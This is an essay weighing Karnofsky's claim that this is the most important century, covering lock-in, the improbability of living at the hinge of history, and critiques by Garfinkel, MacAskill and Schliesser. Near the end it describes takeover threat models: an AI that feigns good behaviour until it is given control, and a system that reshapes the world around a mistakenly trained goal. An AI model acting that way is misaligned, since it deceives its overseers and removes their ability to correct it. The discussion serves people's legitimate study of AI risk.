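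An open future also supports the thesis only if the danger is concentrated in this century. If every century carried the same 1% risk of closing off the future for good, getting through this one would be little more of an achievement than getting through the next. Karnofsky's own argument makes this a real difficulty, because if an open society gets "ever more chances" to lock itself in, an unprotected one could still do so in a later century. This century would settle the matter only if it left behind lasting safeguards. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he suggests locking in a rule that no single person may ever hold all the power.

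The best defence of Karnofsky's conclusion is that preventing something can matter as much as causing it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov persuaded his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo. His decision was important even though no nuclear war followed, because the danger was real, whereas the equal-odds case simply assumes a large danger. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how likely lock-in would be after transformative AI, Karnofsky said "a quarter, a third, a half", and added that he was making up numbers. If the chance of losing an open future this century were one in a thousand, keeping it open would be a much weaker reason to call this the most important century.

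## Whether choices made now would decide the outcome

Suppose ten companies are level in a race to build PASTA, and whichever wins will fix its values in place permanently. The far future will then be settled soon. But if all ten would do much the same thing after winning, it makes little difference which wins. If they would do different things, a donor who raises one company's chance from 10% to 11% affects the far future, but may have no idea whether the effect is good or bad.

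Lock-in supports the claim that the far future could be settled soon. It doesn't support the further claims that what people do now affects how it is settled, or that they can foresee the effect well enough to act on it. Someone could accept everything Karnofsky says about error correction and space settlement and still think that the outcome depends on forces nobody controls or accidents nobody can predict.

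### Whether any generation has chosen its future

In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel generalizes from changes nobody planned, such as the spread of farming. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while strong competition or a lot of random drift continues. It is therefore unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity "lose control" of the future.

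Garfinkel also thinks that over long periods, technology and economics have changed societies more than drifting values have. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the difference between the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have been less than half as large. If so, people who campaigned for particular values in the distant past probably had little lasting effect, because later technologies changed which values could survive.

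Lock-in might make a lasting choice possible for the first time. Garfinkel suggests restating the worry about control as a worry that humanity may have a rare opportunity to coordinate and then lock various things in, and could miss it by mishandling AI. But humanity could miss this opportunity even if AI systems did what their users wanted. He compares this to the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed much more because of politics than engineering.

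In a footnote to the collected edition of Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that earlier generations will also have affected whatever comes after humans, but he calls those effects "highly chaotic and unpredictable" compared with the effects of actions closer to the transition.

His favourite historical example shows how demanding this comparison is. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that people who wanted to help others 300 years ago would have thought about the poor, or about spreading their religion. The steam engine would have seemed a crazy thing to focus on, but he thinks it was probably the right one, "if there's any way to be thinking about it". That condition would have been hard to meet. Even someone in the 1720s who knew that steam power would transform the world would have had to work out whether to speed it up, slow it down or change who controlled it, and the right choice isn't obvious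 even now.

### MacAskill's argument from history

Unlike Karnofsky, the philosopher William MacAskill uses the long life of past ideas as evidence. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. One of his examples is Confucianism. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, it began as a relatively obscure school of thought, became unexpectedly influential under China's Han dynasty, and remained so for over a thousand years.

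MacAskill calls the earlier period, when many Chinese schools of thought competed, a time of plasticity. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period, which AI could end. Writing allowed ideas to influence society for thousands of years, and he expects AI could extend this to millions.

He also thinks that people today have unusual influence. As Prospect explains, a Roman had no easy way to convey information to Han China, so the two civilizations developed almost independently. Modern communications let people try to influence all of present-day civilization at once. But everyone else can try too, so more reach doesn't necessarily give any one person more influence.

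The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, doubts that society is especially easy to change at the moment. He complains that MacAskill offers no measure of how changeable a society is, and himself describes the modern world as having a single global culture. Schliesser also notes that the period when Chinese schools of thought competed is known as the Warring States period. He suspects that ideas flourished then partly because there was no empire, and thinks that anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. He also thinks MacAskill overstates technology's role in fixing values in place, since writing, for example, greatly increased the variety of ideas.

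Schliesser's most direct attack on lock-in concerns its politics. He notes that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution, and he finds it utopian to expect something close to world peace during a climate crisis. This is a fair objection to lock-in by agreement, but it doesn't rule out lock-in by conquest. Karnofsky fears that one power could get so far ahead that it wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

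A thousand years of Confucian influence is very weak evidence for lock-in, because a billion years is a million times as long. If an ideology had an even chance of surviving each thousand years, its chance of surviving a billion years would be 1 in 2^1,000,000. Every past ideology has eventually declined, but that doesn't refute lock-in if technology can remove the causes of decline.

The Chinese case is more relevant to whether people can influence the outcome and foresee their influence. If an obscure school could become dominant, other schools might have won instead, and the choices of a few rulers and scholars may have mattered for centuries. But if its success was unexpected, few people at the time could have known which choices would matter.

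### Why this century rather than another

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. MacAskill replied in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that any such claim is very unlikely to be true before we look at the evidence. If civilization lasts a billion years, there will be ten million centuries, and only one can be the most important, so the initial chance that it is this one would be about one in ten million.

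Karnofsky's figures imply a probability of roughly one in six for the galaxy sense of his thesis. Reaching that from a starting probability of one in ten million would take evidence about two million times as likely to appear in the most important century as in another.

Karnofsky admits that this was close to his own biggest reason for doubt. He replies that this century is already unusual, even if we ignore AI. For example, he calculates that today's rate of economic growth cannot last more than about another 8,200 years. Growth has been this fast for only a couple of centuries, so the whole period of rapid growth can last at most about 84 centuries. If the most important century must be one of these, and each is equally likely, the starting probability for this century is one in 84. Evidence about 17 times as likely to appear in the most important century as in any other would be enough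 to raise that probability to one in six.

This reply assumes that the most important century will be one of rapid growth. The best reason to think so is that growth and new technology drive many important events, and a large share of all future growth may happen in this period. But if society stays open for billions of years, there will be plenty of time for important events of other kinds. Karnofsky's critics say he does too little to connect the general strangeness of our time to his specific claims about AI.

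Another objection is that even if AI transforms the world this century, later revolutions might matter more. Suppose AI is the first of five remaining revolutions, each equally likely to be the most important. If the other four come after 2100, there is a 20% chance that the most important one happens this century. If AI speeds up research so much that three of those four also arrive by 2100, the chance rises to 80%.

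Karnofsky expects such acceleration. In the collected edition, he imagines a digital person in 2080 who claims to live in the most important decade, and still more advanced people who claim to live in the most important day. Both claims can be true along with his own claim about this century if the day falls in that decade and the decade in this century. Lock-in would answer the objection differently, because later revolutions could no longer change who rules or what they value. Without lock-in or extreme acceleration, the objection succeeds against the claim that no later century could matter more.

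The best opportunities to affect the outcome may also have passed already. The world wars, the Cold War and the rise of the West all affected who would be in a position to build advanced AI, and under what kind of government. Karnofsky answers this in a footnote about chaotic effects, but his answer changes what "important" means. The Cold War may have had an enormous effect on the future of AI, so he can rank it below the present only by excluding effects that people couldn't have predicted.

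Some critics of the series complain that Karnofsky never gives a criterion for comparing two centuries, since his two senses of "most important century" cover only what might happen in this one. MacAskill's essay does give a test, roughly whether someone who cares about the long-term future would rather have extra resources spent in one period or another. By that test, a century in which everything was decided but nobody could tell what to do would not be important.

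### Telling good effects from bad ones

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, answers the common objection that the effects of what people do "wash out" over a long enough period. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists several developments that could make those effects persist, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks these developments would have lasting effects "of predictable expected value", though he is not very confident that they will happen.

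*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts much of this but objects that an effect can last even if no one can predict whether it will be good or bad. If people became immortal, the far future would certainly be different. It might be worse, because the same people could hold power forever, or better, because immortals may learn more from their mistakes than mortals do and become much wiser.

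A simple calculation shows how much depends on getting the direction right. Suppose an action changes the chance of a good future by *s*, upwards if the person taking it has understood the situation and downwards if not. If *p* is the chance that they have understood it, then

expected change = *s* × (2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 55%, the expected change is a tenth of *s*. If *p* is 50%, it is zero, even if the effects last billions of years. If *p* is below 50%, longer-lasting effects make the action worse.

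A commenter on Schliesser's post compares longtermists to a ruler in 1000 AD trying to make people in our time happier, and thinks we would laugh at such a ruler's arrogance. Lock-in weakens the comparison because it shortens the forecast. If a society became fixed in 2060, someone today would need to predict events only until then, whereas the medieval ruler would have had to predict ten centuries of change.

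But even a short forecast can leave it unclear whether a choice would make the future better or worse. The same commenter asks whether humans should keep a superintelligent AI under tight control. An uncontrolled system might exterminate us, but a controlled one would belong to some government, which would probably use it as a weapon. Whether tighter control would help depends on which danger is greater.

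Karnofsky has a similar worry about most attempts to improve the far future. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his starting point is "almost nothing I can do will actually make sense", and that he is pickier than MacAskill about which issues to work on. His example is economic stagnation, which MacAskill's book treats as a danger. That suggests we should keep innovating, but other parts of the book suggest we should not develop powerful technology before we know what to do with it. Karnofsky doesn't know which consideration is stronger, so he leaves the issue alone.

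He makes an exception for AI because it could transform the world soon and because he can name specific ways for it to go wrong. This was a change from 2014, when he said he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to improve the far future. By the time of the podcast, deep learning had progressed enough for him to imagine how dangerous systems might arise, and he knew of research that might prevent them. He still expected most attempts to fail. He described his job as finding ten things to try, nine of which "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth makes up for them.

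### If nothing becomes permanent

Karnofsky argues in the November essay that even without lock-in, this century could be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike us. Such a transition can be irreversible even if what follows keeps changing. The spread of farming did not permanently fix anyone's values, but hunter-gatherers never regained control of most of the land they had lost. If AI systems with their own objectives took over the galaxy, humans might likewise never get another chance to run it, however much the AI systems changed later.

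The stakes are much lower without lock-in if the effects of the transition gradually fade. Suppose a good transition improves life afterwards, but 1% of the remaining improvement disappears every century. Over all future time, the total benefit would equal 100 centuries of the full improvement. If the improvement were locked in for a billion years, the total would be ten million centuries, or 100,000 times as much. Even 100 centuries is enough to make the transition very important, especially if the population is far larger than today's.

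The fallback also depends on people having some influence over the transition and some idea of how to use it. Both assumptions are easier to defend than the claim that people can influence the next billion years. Preventing AI from killing everyone now alive would be good whether or not anything becomes permanent, and people can know this without a theory of the far future.

### Caution, competition and vigilance

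Karnofsky contrasts two views on handling the transition. On the "caution" view, the main danger is that everyone moves too fast and builds misaligned AI, so developers should slow down and cooperate. On the "competition" view, what matters most is who develops powerful AI first, so people should help the developers or countries they trust. The advice conflicts because helping one side win can speed up the race. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky says he is less keen than most newcomers to the subject on picking a favourite and helping it race ahead.

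*Call to Vigilance* ends the series without the usual call to action because Karnofsky is unsure which actions help. The idea of a most important century makes him want to sit down and think, and somewhat want to vomit. He asks readers to take whatever "robustly good actions" they can, rather than rushing to "do something" and then moving on. He also asks them to put themselves in a better position to act later, for instance by learning about AI and national security or moving into relevant careers.

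Karnofsky is similarly cautious about using lock-in for good ends. When Dwarkesh Patel asks whether he would press a button to fix a reasonably good future in place, he says he doesn't think much about powers he will never have and shouldn't have. He would rather keep options open, at least until most people are rightly confident about what a good world looks like.

Patel then asks whether AI alignment is itself a form of lock-in, since its purpose is to stop AI from drifting away from human values, which may be flawed. Karnofsky replies that he mostly sees alignment as a way to avoid accidents. A company might unintentionally train a powerful system to put as much money as possible into one bank account. The system might then organize the world around that goal, locking in something unrelated to anything humans value. He adds that if alignment succeeds, people could still use obedient AI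 to lock in a bad future.

He discusses that danger at more length in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, six months after he joined Anthropic. He guesses that a human is less likely than misaligned AI to take over the world, but that a human takeover would probably be worse, because humans are more likely to be vindictive or to want others to suffer. He thinks people concerned about AI have focused slightly too much on misalignment relative to human takeover.

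By then he was also much more optimistic about finding useful things to do. He lists 39 projects, such as training deceptive models to study deception, and preventing anyone from giving a model secret loyalties. Researchers can often tell whether they have solved problems like these. But he points out that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of everything. In that case, good results in the meantime would be little evidence that the work had succeeded.

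Karnofsky's views on competition are now harder to separate from his job at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours notes that his wife's position there gives him a large financial stake in the company. He argues that if safety-minded people left the leading companies, progress would slow only slightly, because many of their rivals want to race anyway. He thinks Anthropic can do more good by staying competitive and developing safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. He still wants the world to develop AI more slowly, and sees no way to make the risk low unless governments play an important part.

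MacAskill has also moved towards keeping options open. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argues against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make unnoticed errors permanent. He thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so.
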